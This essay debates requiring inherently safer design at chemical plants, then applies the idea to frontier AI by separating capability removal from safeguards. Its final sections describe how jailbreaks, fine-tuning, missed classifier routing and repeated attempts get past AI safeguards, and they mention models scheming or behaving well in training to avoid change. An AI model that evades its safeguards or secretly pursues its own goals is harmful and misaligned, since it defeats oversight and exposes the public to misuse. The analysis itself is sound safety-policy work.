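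Real attackers probably fall between these extremes. Crowley expected the next ones to be "self-starters" acting alone, who may know only the plants near their homes. Some attackers may look for the easiest target rather than the deadliest. They would avoid a well-guarded site but might attack one with a small stock, where they would do less harm. Others may want to hit a particular city and give up if they can't.

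The example shows only that a large enough cut in possible deaths outweighs a smaller cut in the chance that an attack succeeds, and that this advantage can disappear if attackers switch to other targets. It assumes that a twentyfold reduction is available and does not create danger elsewhere. It also leaves out accidents, which strengthen the case for smaller stocks.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

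A company that causes a disaster can lose no more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed with a model that people and firms have too little reason to be careful when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that they also take up dangerous activities too often, because they weigh the benefits against only part of the expected harm.

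Suppose a plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a release that would do $20 billion of harm, and its owner has $200 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the owner's expected loss is only $100,000. Better guards that halved the chance of a release would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year and save the owner $50,000. Storing less of the chemical, so that a release would do only $2 billion of harm, would prevent $9 million a year but save the owner nothing, because either claim would bankrupt it.

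Under limited liability, an owner still has some reason to pay for guards, but little reason to make a catastrophe smaller unless doing so would bring the harm below the value of the company's assets. Limited liability is therefore a better argument for requiring safer design than for requiring security.

Voinovich and the committee's chairman, James Inhofe, replied that owners do not want an attack, which would destroy their property and kill people. The $200 million in the example already includes that property. The calculation leaves out any concern owners may have for their staff and neighbours, but Lautenberg did not think the public should rely on that concern. He said that in Paterson, New Jersey, where he came from, the owners of an asbestos factory had known what was going on while their workers were being harmed.

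The liability argument is weaker for very large companies, which can pay for most accidents, unless they keep a dangerous plant in a subsidiary with few assets. Legislators could instead require operators to hold enough assets or insurance to cover the harm they might cause. Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can see how much care they take, and less careful when insurers cannot. Insurers can check the size of a tank fairly easily, so they could charge less to insure a small one and leave the choice of design to the operator.

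That works only if insurers will sell the coverage. Crowley told the senators that chemical sites may not have enough to compensate everyone harmed in a worst-case release. He quoted the railways' trade association as saying that insurers would not cover the multi-billion-dollar risks of carrying the most dangerous chemicals. Railways had to carry these chemicals anyway, which may explain why the head of the association supported finding safer substitutes.

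Crowley and Beebe, who both support safer design, suggested limiting liability for companies that adopt safer technology. This could encourage companies to switch, but Dari-Mattiacci (2004) points out that a legal limit has the same drawback as a lack of assets, since the company would again pay for only part of the harm. A limit would also be a poor reward for the companies with the weakest incentives. If the law capped liability at $500 million, the owner with $200 million in assets would gain nothing by qualifying.

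### Safer designs that already exist

Supporters could point to many sites that had already reduced their hazards. The Center for American Progress surveyed about 1,800 facilities that had left EPA's accident programme and found 284 that had switched to less hazardous chemicals or processes, or moved to safer locations. Crowley said these changes had reduced or removed the danger to at least 38 million people. Of the 195 facilities that reported their costs, 87% had spent less than $1 million and about half less than $100,000. Barack Obama, then a senator, said about a third of the surveyed facilities expected to save money or become more profitable.

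Chemical manufacturers and refineries had some options too. Crowley said that a plant in Victoria, Texas, had changed its process to use up methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal, as soon as it was made. He also said that about two-thirds of American refineries already used alternatives to hydrofluoric acid, mostly sulphuric acid.

Senator Christopher Bond objected that supporters were treating water plants as typical of an industry with hundreds of thousands of different processes. Crowley conceded in a written answer that the vast majority of the facilities in his survey used chemicals rather than making them. Water plants also differ from one another. Inhofe cited a study by the city of Phoenix that found bleach would lose strength in the desert heat and the city would have to cool its supply.

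The cost figures also come only from facilities that chose to change, which were probably the ones where changing was cheap. Joseph Biden, then a senator, used them to estimate that the government could convert 300 high-risk chemical facilities for $300 million, taking $1 million each as a "top-end estimate". But 13% of the facilities that reported costs had spent more than $1 million, and few of the surveyed facilities were high-risk chemical manufacturers.

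These objections do not refute the claim that practicable safer designs exist at some sites. Crowley proposed starting with chlorine, ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which by EPA's count accounted for more than half of the chemical processes that threatened nearby communities. The objections are much weaker against a rule that requires a change only where a plant has a cheap alternative than against a rule that assumes every plant has one.

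### Why companies might not switch

Inhofe thought the survey supported his side, because 284 facilities had changed without a federal requirement. He concluded that companies would change when it made business sense. Crowley replied that the changes were too slow and that only 10% of those facilities had endangered 100,000 people or more.

He estimated that eliminating the danger at this pace would take another 45 years. Other figures given at the hearing imply a much longer time. Ten per cent of 284 is about 28 facilities in roughly seven years, or four a year. Obama counted more than 860 facilities that each threatened over 100,000 people, and converting them all at that rate would take more than two centuries. The survey may have missed many conversions, so neither estimate is a reliable forecast.

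The sites that kept their chemicals may have had good reasons, so a slow pace does not prove that companies are making a mistake. When Senator James Jeffords asked about the nearly 3,000 water plants still using chlorine gas, the security consultant David Moore said they had probably considered the alternatives, though he did not know the details.

Nicholas Ashford, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that companies often do not look for safer alternatives. In *The Encouragement of Technological Change for Preventing Chemical Accidents*, Ashford, Gobbell and colleagues (1993) wrote about moving firms towards "primary prevention", which means changing a process to make it less dangerous. Ashford and Zwetsloot later argued that firms concentrate on assessing the risks of their existing equipment when they should be searching for alternatives. They proposed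 an audit to find where a safer process is needed, followed by an analysis of the specific options.

Crowley cited a study of four European facilities, which found more than two dozen ways to reduce chemical hazards. Most would have paid for themselves in under two years. If those estimates were right, managers had been missing profitable changes, which suggests that habit or ignorance held them back more than cost did. Four facilities are too few to show how common this is. The finding also supports a duty to study safer designs more than a duty to adopt them, since managers who learn of a profitable change already have a reason to make it.

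Money already spent on a plant is a different kind of obstacle to adopting a safer design. Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* points out that by the time a plant is running, customers may also have adapted their own processes to its product. Suppose a hazardous unit costs $35 million to build and a safer one costs $40 million. A company building its first unit would pay $5 million extra for the safer one, but a company that already has the hazardous unit would pay the full $40 million. Waiting until the old unit wears out may be right, unless the danger to other people justifies the cost of replacing it sooner. Sunk capital is therefore a reason to require safer designs mainly when it combines with limited liability.

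Companies can also fail to act on dangers they have already identified. Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, cites the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, which had a massive explosion during Hurricane Harvey. The plant's 2014 emergency plans listed hurricanes and power loss as major hazards but included no assessment of what the plant would do in either case. Minovi, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wants companies to be required to identify and adopt safer technologies. The Arkema case supports requiring adoption, because the company had identified the danger and still not prepared for it.

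Pressure from neighbours might make up for some of this, but only if they know about the danger. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), written with eleven other groups, reports that people in Philadelphia learned they lived in a worst-case zone only after a multi-mile evacuation or a near-disaster. In 2019 an explosion hit a Philadelphia refinery that used hydrofluoric acid. By the company's worst-case estimate, an acid cloud could have travelled more than seven miles and affected over a million people.

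### Whether a regulator can require it

Supporters tried to write a requirement that would not make officials run chemical plants. Jeffords said he had never wanted to make safer technology mandatory at every site, only "where practicable". Crowley suggested that DHS declare chlorine gas an unacceptable risk at water plants near cities and let each operator choose bleach, ultraviolet light or another alternative. He also accepted a compromise under which the most dangerous sites would have to study their options more rigorously than other sites.

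These proposals would work best for common processes with several known substitutes. At a plant with an unusual process, officials would still have to judge the operator's claim that nothing safer was practicable.

Another objection to a duty is that it could push plants into changes that only move the danger elsewhere. Obama argued that this was a reason for DHS to be involved, because a single plant has little incentive to consider the whole system. DHS officials had told the committee's staff that plants acting alone might reduce their own risk but increase the total. Hendershot, who opposed a mandate, agreed that this was possible and that DHS could help plants understand the wider effects. He added that a plant would have little reason to accept more danger itself to make the whole system safer, and that DHS might have to offer it money or other incentives.

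Lisa Jackson, who ran New Jersey's environmental department, gave the only direct evidence from a state with a security-related duty. She testified that compliance was excellent, the costs were "not astronomical" and she knew of no facility that had closed or left the state because of the rules. But the state's order was seven months old and required only studies, so her testimony is weak evidence of how a duty to implement safer designs would work.

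Environmental and labour groups made a similar case against EPA's 2026 proposal. Earthjustice argues that weakening the 2024 rule would violate the Clean Air Act, and that the country cannot trust companies to put safety before profit voluntarily. The United Steelworkers and the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, joined a press conference in March to defend the rule. Minovi complains that EPA cited the burden on companies but ignored the benefits to workers and neighbours.

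Earthjustice counts more than 20,150 people who were injured or sought medical treatment because of incidents at these facilities between 2004 and 2025, and over 764,000 who had to evacuate or shelter indoors. These totals show that existing protection often fails, but not how many of the incidents a safer design would have prevented or how many of those designs would have been practicable.

Beebe accepts that guards fail, that liability is limited and that companies are slow to change, but still opposes a mandate, arguing that a single prescriptive rule would not suit both large and small companies. Beebe instead proposes taxes on toxic chemicals and incentives for investment. A tax would give an operator a reason to reduce its stock of chemicals even if a disaster would cost far more than the operator could pay, and officials would not have to judge the operator's process. But the tax would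 have to reflect how dangerous each stock was, which depends partly on how many people live nearby.

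## The argument for leaving design to the operator

Most of the engineers who testified against a design mandate wanted companies to use safer designs but objected to making them compulsory. Dennis Hendershot had written large parts of the standard book on the subject. David Moore, whose consulting firm was updating that book, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works in 2006 that his ultimate goal was for every company to apply its principles. A second group thought safer design had no place in security policy. James Inhofe, the committee's chairman, called it an environmental concept that Greenpeace and others had repackaged after September 2001. Charlie Cott, who spoke for farm suppliers, could not see how it counted as a security measure.

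None of these witnesses was neutral. More than 80 companies belonged to Hendershot's organisation, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, and Moore advised chemical companies. But Moore's firm did the studies that New Jersey and Contra Costa County required, so a national requirement would probably have brought it more work.

Opponents of a design requirement argued that operators know their processes better than officials do, that nobody can measure whether one process is safer overall than another, and that a change at one plant can increase the danger somewhere else. They added that existing plants are expensive to rebuild and that a security law is the wrong place for rules on design. Even if any of these points is right, the law could still impose some duty on operators, because a good reason not to order a design change may not be a reason against requiring a study.

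### Who knows the process

Hendershot told the Senate committee that companies make tens of thousands of chemical products, most of them by specialised processes. He had seen about 50 uses of ammonia alone. After 36 years in the industry, he felt qualified to judge safer designs for only a limited number of technologies. He doubted that an official who studied a process for a few weeks could do better than the people who ran it.

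Changing a process can also affect customers, because it leaves different impurities in the product. Hendershot warned that even small traces can set off a dangerous reaction in another company's plant. Drug ingredients are a particular problem. *Testimony of Stephen Poorman* (Poorman, 2010) opposed the 2009 House bill on behalf of a trade association of nearly 300 mostly small chemical manufacturers. The bill would have let DHS order changes at sites in the two most dangerous tiers. One member had made ibuprofen by the same process for 31 years, and millions of people had taken the drug without harm from its known impurities. A different process would probably need new approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which Poorman said could take one to four years.

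These are good reasons for officials not to choose a plant's process, but supporters of a duty mostly did not want them to. Joseph Biden told the committee that every proposal he had seen let the facility pick its own alternative. A plant's engineers may also know its process well and still have little reason to change it, because they work for an owner who may pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe.

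A duty to study safer designs avoids most of this problem because the operator's own staff can do the work. Lisa Jackson of New Jersey's environmental department said most plants there had used their own engineers and operators for the 2005 reviews. The results stayed on site, where inspectors could read them without taking away trade secrets. Of the 45 chemical plants she counted, about a third had scheduled further measures to reduce risk, about a third had identified measures but not scheduled them, and the rest had nothing more to recommend.

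Hendershot opposed even this duty, asking who would judge whether a company had sincerely considered its options. He thought companies that believed in safer design would look for it anyway, while the rest would produce paperwork, perhaps make some small improvements and carry on as before. He also worried that engineers would treat the search as a task to finish once and forget. He suggested waiting a few years and then checking whether the rules in New Jersey and Contra Costa had actually reduced hazards.

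New Jersey's 2010 report partly supports him. Most of the measures were minor, but a few plants got rid of large stocks of dangerous chemicals.

### No agreed scale

Inhofe read the committee a line from a Texas A&M University paper saying that "a systematic methodology to measure inherent safety does not exist". Hendershot and Moore both agreed. Engineers were familiar with the difficulty of weighing a fire hazard against a toxic one, and Hendershot added that the safer choice can depend on the location. A one-story house is safer than a two-story house if the danger is falling downstairs, but in New Orleans many people survived the flooding after Hurricane Katrina by going up to a higher floor or the attic.

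Moore thought that without a scale, regulators would make subjective and uneven decisions, and companies would face enormous litigation over whether they had properly considered safer designs. Poorman asked who would pay if DHS overruled a company and the process DHS preferred then caused an accident. That is a fair question if an official imposes a specific design, and Congress could answer it by having the government cover the loss. The problem is smaller if the law requires the company to reduce a danger but lets its engineers choose the method.

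Hendershot suspected that any good lawyer could easily prove compliance with such a vague duty. Jackson reported excellent compliance in New Jersey, which is closer to Hendershot's prediction than to the flood of lawsuits Moore expected. The duty may have been reasonable, easy to satisfy, or both.

If a law aims to protect neighbours from a toxic cloud, a regulator can compare how far the largest release would spread under each option without knowing which process is safer overall. New Jersey has made companies calculate this distance since 1998, using a concentration about a tenth of the lethal level to mark the edge of the cloud. The comparison ignores other dangers, such as fire or harm to workers, so it is a poor basis for an automatic order to switch processes, but it is good enough to show which plants should look for alternatives.

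The rules that opponents preferred also lacked a scale. DHS could not measure how much its security standards reduced the chance of a successful attack. Simple thresholds produced odd results under CFATS too. Langerman complained that a university with fewer than 50 bottles of nitric acid, spread over more than 1,000 laboratories, had to file the same screening questionnaire as a chemical plant. He wanted separate rules for laboratories.

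In his written statement to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, Moore himself quoted a white paper from a process safety centre at Texas A&M. It suggested that a law could explicitly require companies to evaluate safer designs as part of their ordinary hazard analysis, but that enforcing anything "beyond evaluation" would be almost impossible. On that view, the lack of a measurement scale is a much stronger objection to a duty to adopt safer designs than to a duty to evaluate them.

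### Ninety cylinders for one rail car

Poorman gives a larger version of the Center's comparison between cylinders and a truck. A site that uses 90 tons of chlorine a year can receive it in one rail car or in ninety one-ton cylinders.

The probabilities and death tolls below are invented. Each time workers connect a container, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all its contents escape. Any release kills one worker on average. It also kills 1,000 residents if it comes from the rail car, or five residents if it comes from a cylinder.

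| | One rail car | Ninety cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Largest release from one container | 90 tons | 1 ton |
| Expected releases per year | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Average time between releases | 10,000 years | about 111 years |
| Expected tons released per year | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Expected worker deaths per year | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Expected resident deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.045 |

With the cylinders, the largest release from one container is ninety times smaller, but releases are ninety times more frequent, so the expected amount of chlorine released does not change. Residents are safer, while workers face ninety times the danger. Total expected deaths fall from about 0.1 a year to 0.054, so a regulator who counted every life equally would choose the cylinders.

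That result depends on how many people a one-ton release kills. If each one killed 15 residents instead of five, the cylinders would cause 0.144 expected deaths a year and the rail car would be the better choice. At ten deaths per release, the two options are about equal. An official who looked only at the largest release would prefer the cylinders in every case.

Using cylinders does not guarantee even the smaller worst case. If all ninety stand together and a bomb or a fire opens them all, 90 tons escape, as before. To prevent this, the operator has to space the cylinders out or keep only a few on site at a time, and keeping fewer on site means more deliveries. Even without that limit, the site would need nine deliveries a year instead of one, at ten cylinders to a truck.

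Opponents gave other examples. Poorman described a company that used a small amount of a hazardous catalyst. Without it, the company would have to run its reaction at a higher temperature and pressure, which might be more dangerous. Inhofe said that lead levels in Washington's drinking water had risen after a switch from chlorine to chloramines, another disinfectant, and that studies attributed the rise to the switch.

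P. J. Crowley, who supported requiring safer design, accepted that it can move danger elsewhere but argued that total risk can still fall. If many water plants switch to bleach, most of the remaining chlorine is at the factories that make it, and guards can concentrate on those. He also defended rerouting chlorine rail cars away from the Capitol and through Hagerstown, Maryland, because he thought terrorists were much more likely to attack Washington. He may have been right, but the change exposed people in Hagerstown to danger to protect people in Washington, and an estimate of total risk does not show whether that was fair.

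Cutting a site's stocks could move danger elsewhere, which is a strong reason not to order every site to do it but a weak reason to leave the decision entirely to the operator. Operators can also move danger onto the roads, and CFATS could encourage them to. They know the most about their own processes, but Hendershot conceded to the Senate committee that they may lack the information to predict the effects on other companies.

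A duty to assess would require someone to do this kind of calculation before the plant changed anything. The House bill would have gone further by requiring DHS to make findings about feasibility, cost and the transfer of risk before it ordered a change. Poorman replied that busy officials "sitting miles away reviewing documents" would still be second-guessing the experts. This objection, that officials know less than the experts, applies more to ordering a change than to requiring the calculation.

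### Changing a plant that already exists

Hendershot gave the committee the example of a plant that uses a hazardous chemical at full strength, where someone suggests what sounds like a simple change, diluting it to 25% in water. If the chemistry still works, the reactor may have to be three or four times larger to hold the water. The pipes no longer fit, and the building may be too small or its steel frame too weak, in which case the company needs a new building. By then the company is close to replacing the whole plant, and it may decide to build abroad or stop making the product. The same change might be cheap at a plant with a bigger building.

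Ordering changes at many plants could also shift prices. If a large manufacturer stops using one raw material and starts using another, Hendershot explained, the first becomes cheaper and the second more expensive. Competitors that keep the old process, possibly overseas, then gain an advantage. An American mandate could therefore make the hazardous process more profitable in countries without such a mandate.

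Some of the industry's other estimates are hard to believe. Poorman described a maker of electronics chemicals that used small amounts of hydrochloric acid in a product bringing in about $30 million a year. Without the acid, Poorman said, the company would lose at least half its workforce, or 60 jobs, and finding alternatives "could easily require billions of dollars". But the House bill would have allowed an order only after DHS had found the change technically and economically feasible. Spending billions to keep a product that brings in $30 million a year would fail any sensible version of that test. Cott warned that less effective fertilisers would reduce yields, and that losing one bushel of maize per acre would cost Missouri's farmers $5 million. He did not show that a mandate would force farmers to use such fertilisers.

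The objection is much stronger for complex plants in general. Moore reported in 2002 that companies in Contra Costa had found safer design difficult or even infeasible to apply to existing processes. In 2006 he expected New Jersey's reviews to lead to very limited changes at most complex plants, and he was largely right about their size.

EPA's 2026 proposal to limit assessment to new processes follows the same reasoning. When EPA wrote the original RMP rule in 1996, some commenters asked it to make companies analyse alternative technologies. EPA refused because it thought that hazard review teams already suggested safer alternatives regularly and that a formal search would bring no additional benefit.

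Moore similarly said that most of the industry already practised safer design but did not document it. That is hard to reconcile with his warning that a duty to consider safer designs would take an enormous effort. Writing down a comparison that engineers already make should add fairly little work, so if the effort would be enormous, many of them have probably not been making it. Some of the effort could come from preparing records that would survive a lawsuit, but a law can limit that by specifying what the records must contain.

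Jackson argued that safer design also applies to existing plants. She quoted the Center's 1996 book, which Hendershot had helped write: "It is never too late to consider inherently safer alternatives." The book cited major improvements at plants that had run for many years. Jackson added that a later review can find technology that did not exist when the company built the plant.

The cost of rebuilding is a good argument against ordering all existing plants to convert, and a reason to delay some changes until equipment needs replacing anyway. But by EPA's estimates, a study of safer designs costs far less than rebuilding, so the expense of rebuilding does not justify exempting existing plants from the study.

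### Security law and environmental policy

Michael Chertoff, then Secretary of Homeland Security, warned against using a security law for "achieving environmental ends that are unrelated to security". Inhofe told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that disputes over safer design had already delayed two security bills. He traced the idea to 1990s campaigns to ban chlorine and said anyone who wanted to pursue it should use another bill.

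The history does not settle whether safer design improves security. Jackson cited 2002 security guidelines in which the Center for Chemical Process Safety said that inherently safer design applied directly to the security of hazardous materials. Moore was their lead author. Hendershot also accepted that reducing the amount of a toxic material, or how hazardous it is, would reduce the harm from an attack. Biden argued that the threat of attack gave Congress a new reason to act, because earlier regulators had written rules for plants running as intended.

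Still, a safer process is not always a more secure one. Moore gave several examples:

- A simpler control system can reduce operators' mistakes but be easier for an attacker to compromise.
- Running a reaction at a lower temperature and pressure makes accidents less likely, but an attacker may be able to disable the plant just as easily.
- A refinery that replaces hydrofluoric acid with sulphuric acid needs more deliveries, and each one brings a vehicle through the gate.
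- A plant with a small stock of raw material has to shut down sooner if its supplies stop.

Security measures may be all that a seller can add to some products, because what makes them dangerous also makes them useful to attackers. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, was used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Cott, whose cooperative sold it, said that most farms able to switch to something else had already done so. The cooperative kept selling it, but stopped selling it in bags or to anyone outside farming, and recorded buyers' names and addresses where the law required this.

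These examples support letting security officials weigh safer design against other measures, but they do not show that a security law should ignore safer design. Even Chertoff, according to Barack Obama, had said in March 2006 that he was open to requiring high-risk sites to consider safer approaches. Senator James Jeffords pointed out that Inhofe's own security bill in the previous Congress would have required alternatives where practicable, although the owner would have decided what was practicable.

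The objection about purpose is at most a reason to keep design duties out of security laws. It does not apply to a rule on accidents such as EPA's, which Congress authorised specifically to address accidents. Hendershot thought environmental legislation was a better place to discuss safer design. Senator George Voinovich said that EPA and the workplace safety agency already regulated safer design adequately, but ten years earlier EPA had refused to require companies even to analyse it. If Congress had left safer design to EPA and EPA had left it to companies, no federal rule would have covered it.

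### Incentives instead of orders

The engineers who favoured safer design suggested other ways to spread it. Hendershot wanted the government to copy EPA's programme for green chemistry, which used education, conferences and awards. Langerman proposed research grants, tax breaks and a guaranteed preference in government purchasing. Moore wanted public money spent on defining safer design and finding ways to compare its benefits with any new risks.

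These measures could help companies that do not know about an alternative or cannot afford the initial cost. An award does much less to persuade an owner with too few assets to pay for a disaster. A large enough tax break could persuade that owner to change, but taxpayers would then pay to remove a danger the company created.

Poorman thought CFATS already gave companies enough encouragement. By March 2010, he said, more than 1,000 sites, about 15% of those DHS had provisionally classed as high-risk, had changed their processes or stocks enough to leave the programme. He presented these changes as safer overall and free of any transfer of risk, but gave no evidence for either claim. He had also told the senators that nobody knew how to compare the inherent safety of two processes. He suggested that DHS might study the sites that had left, which could have shown how many had replaced a chemical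 and how many had only arranged smaller deliveries.

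## What counts as hazard reduction in an AI model

Blue Plains got rid of its chlorine by sending away six railcars. An AI developer can't remove a model's dangerous abilities this way, because they are stored in the same numbers as its useful ones. Some measures can still make a model less able to do harm, and this capability reduction is the closest counterpart to inherently safer design. A safeguard leaves the ability in place and restricts its use. The distinction matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

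### How a model gains its abilities

A language model is a program that does arithmetic with billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each attempt to make the model's predictions slightly better. The model becomes able to answer chemistry questions without anyone programming chemistry into it, because capturing some chemistry in the weights improves its predictions of chemistry texts.

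Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate, and adjust its weights to favour answers that people or other AI models rate highly. This stage can also add abilities, for example when developers reward a model for completing programming tasks.

Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. The model then works from those weights and the text in its context window, which holds the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents or search results. Developers can add software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can resume training, which developers call fine-tuning.

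### Sorting the measures

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, lists three ways to limit a model's capabilities. Developers can filter the training data, using keywords or automated classifiers to leave out material such as detailed attack methods. They can try to make a trained model unlearn specific knowledge, by training it further to overwrite that knowledge or by altering how the model stores it. They can also use a large model to train a specialised one, which might be excellent at medical diagnosis but know too little to help with biological weapons. A developer would then need several specialised models to cover different uses, which costs more.

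Limiting a model's autonomy can be hazard reduction or only a security measure, depending on how the developer does it. A model that was never trained to carry out long tasks alone may do them badly, which makes the model itself less hazardous. Withholding tools from a capable model, such as the ability to run programs or send messages, is only a security measure, because a customer can restore the autonomy by connecting the tools.

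The other measures are safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are often smaller AI models, scan requests and answers and can block them. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a user's account, and restricted access limits some uses to vetted people. Protecting the weights keeps thieves from running the model without any of these controls.

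| Measure | What it acts on | Is the ability still there? | Nearest level in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What the model learns | No, if it works | Inherent |
| Unlearning | The trained weights | No, if it works | Inherent |
| Training a narrower or less autonomous model | What the model learns | No, if it works | Inherent |
| Running the model on an isolated computer | The model's surroundings | Yes | Passive |
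| Refusal training | The trained weights | Yes | Active |
| Classifiers and automated monitoring | Requests and answers | Yes | Active |
| Vetting users and reviewing flagged requests | Users and staff | Yes | Procedural |
| Protecting the weights | The developer's computers and staff | Yes | A mixture |

The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that developers relied more on measures they apply after deployment because they could implement and test these more reliably. Its members also sell access to their models, which gives them a commercial reason to guard their models' abilities rather than remove them.

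A simple test for hazard reduction is whether a measure would still limit what the model could do if every safeguard failed at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes two arguments that a model is safe from misuse. A developer can argue that tests show the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that skilled testers attacked the safeguards and could not get enough harmful help. Capability reduction can support the first argument, while a safeguard can support only the second.

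### Refusal training

Refusal training isn't hazard reduction, but it is easily mistaken for it because, like unlearning, it changes the model's weights. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier model is safe, discusses refusal training under the heading "Hazard Elimination" to show that elimination is not always possible. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. The paper notes that users may still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

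Elsewhere in the paper, Feakins and colleagues treat the same method, feedback training, as risk reduction. They explain that a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because its training data covers relevant topics, and that developers can't completely design out this ability because there is too much data. Feedback training makes a harmful answer less likely, and further measures address some of the remaining risk.

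Where the danger is misuse, training a model to refuse harmful requests is better described as risk reduction than hazard reduction. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour without altering what it can do, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. Refusal training is closer to an active control than to the thick-walled reactor. Both have built-in protection and leave the danger inside, but the wall holds any reaction up to a certain pressure, while the model has to recognise each dangerous request, however the user words it.

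Feakins and colleagues also list guardrails and limits on who can use a model as ways to make harm less severe. In the security formula, these mostly reduce vulnerability, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A user who gets past the guardrails can still use all of the model's capabilities, so the possible harm is as large as before.

Training can count as hazard reduction if the danger comes from the model itself. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions without any user asking it to, so its own tendencies are part of the hazard. Training that really removed a harmful tendency would reduce that hazard, even if the model stayed just as capable. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Developers cannot yet be sure what such a result means, because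 a model might behave well during training to avoid further changes. As with chemical processes, whether a measure counts as hazard reduction depends on which hazard is meant.

### Knowledge that comes back through a search

If a developer filters detailed virology out of the training data, a user can still paste a textbook chapter into the context window, or the model can find one with a search tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous knowledge can return this way or through fine-tuning. A chemical plant has a similar weakness if it removes its chlorine tank but can order a truckload at any time.

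If hazardous knowledge is filtered out of a model's training data, how much of it a search tool can restore probably depends on the kind of knowledge. The model can look up a published fact in seconds. Searching is less likely to restore practical judgement, such as knowing which of several laboratory methods will fail, and it cannot find unpublished material. Filtering can therefore make a model much less hazardous on its own but only slightly less hazardous with a search tool.

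A regulator would have to specify whether to test the model alone or with tools. People mostly use frontier models with tools, so a test without them would make filtering the training data look more effective than it is. In its latest weapons tests, Anthropic generally gave the experts web search and research tools as well as the model, according to its *System Card* (2026). A developer could also block searches for dangerous material, but the block would be a safeguard that someone could switch off or get around.

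### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users, whom Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described as partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The two products differ in who can use which abilities, but the hazard in the weights is the same.

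Fable's safeguards refuse some requests and pass others to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. For instance, Fable will look for security flaws in a program's source code, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that requests to write exploits, code that takes advantage of such flaws, go to an Opus model. The previous version, Fable 5, worked similarly, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the substitute model lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

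This resembles substitution because a less hazardous model answers the dangerous question, but it depends on a classifier to make the switch each time, like the sensor that slows a robot's gripper when a person approaches. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the stronger model receives it, and only that model's refusal training might still prevent an answer. A company could avoid this failure by offering only the Opus model, but everyone would lose the stronger model's other uses.

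The two products also give a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since the weights are identical, most of the gap probably comes from the safeguards, though some of it may be chance. Removing an ability from the model, by contrast, would take it away from vetted scientists and security staff too.

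### Where the chemical comparison breaks down

**Useful and dangerous abilities overlap.** Blue Plains could clean water without chlorine gas, but in AI the dangerous ability is often the one that people want. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of training data on pathogens, which lets a model help develop vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Petrol and ammonium nitrate are dual-use too, but a model can also combine harmless knowledge, such as general chemistry and optimisation methods, into help with a dangerous synthesis. Developers therefore cannot make a complete list of knowledge to leave out, the way DHS listed dangerous chemicals.

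**A model's abilities are harder to measure than a stock of chemicals.** Under CFATS, an operator could compare its stock with a threshold in pounds. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses that threshold, and chose to treat it as if it does. When the company asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0.

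Automated tests give more precise numbers, but these can be just as hard to interpret. On a virology test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Their order reversed after Anthropic updated how it ran the test, with Opus 5 scoring 0.55 and Mythos 5 scoring 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. A law that required developers to cut an ability by a tenth would be very hard to enforce with such a test.

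**Models are easy to copy.** Someone who steals a ton of chlorine has only that ton, but someone who steals a model's weights can make any number of copies and give them away, while the developer keeps the original. Reducing the number of copies from a hundred to ten therefore does little to reduce the hazard, so "minimise" has no direct counterpart here. Outsiders can also copy abilities without stealing the weights, by training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reports that some do this with thousands of fake accounts, and warns that they can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards.

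Free copying can also help the developer. Each water plant that gives up chlorine has to pay for its own conversion, but a developer that removes an ability from a model before release removes it from every copy. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also improve a classifier for all users at once.

**Attackers and testers can try repeatedly.** Someone probing a chatbot may risk only a banned account, while an intruder at a chemical plant risks arrest on the first attempt. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is about 63%. Developers can reduce that chance by detecting repeated attempts and closing the account, which is harder if the attacker has thousands of accounts.

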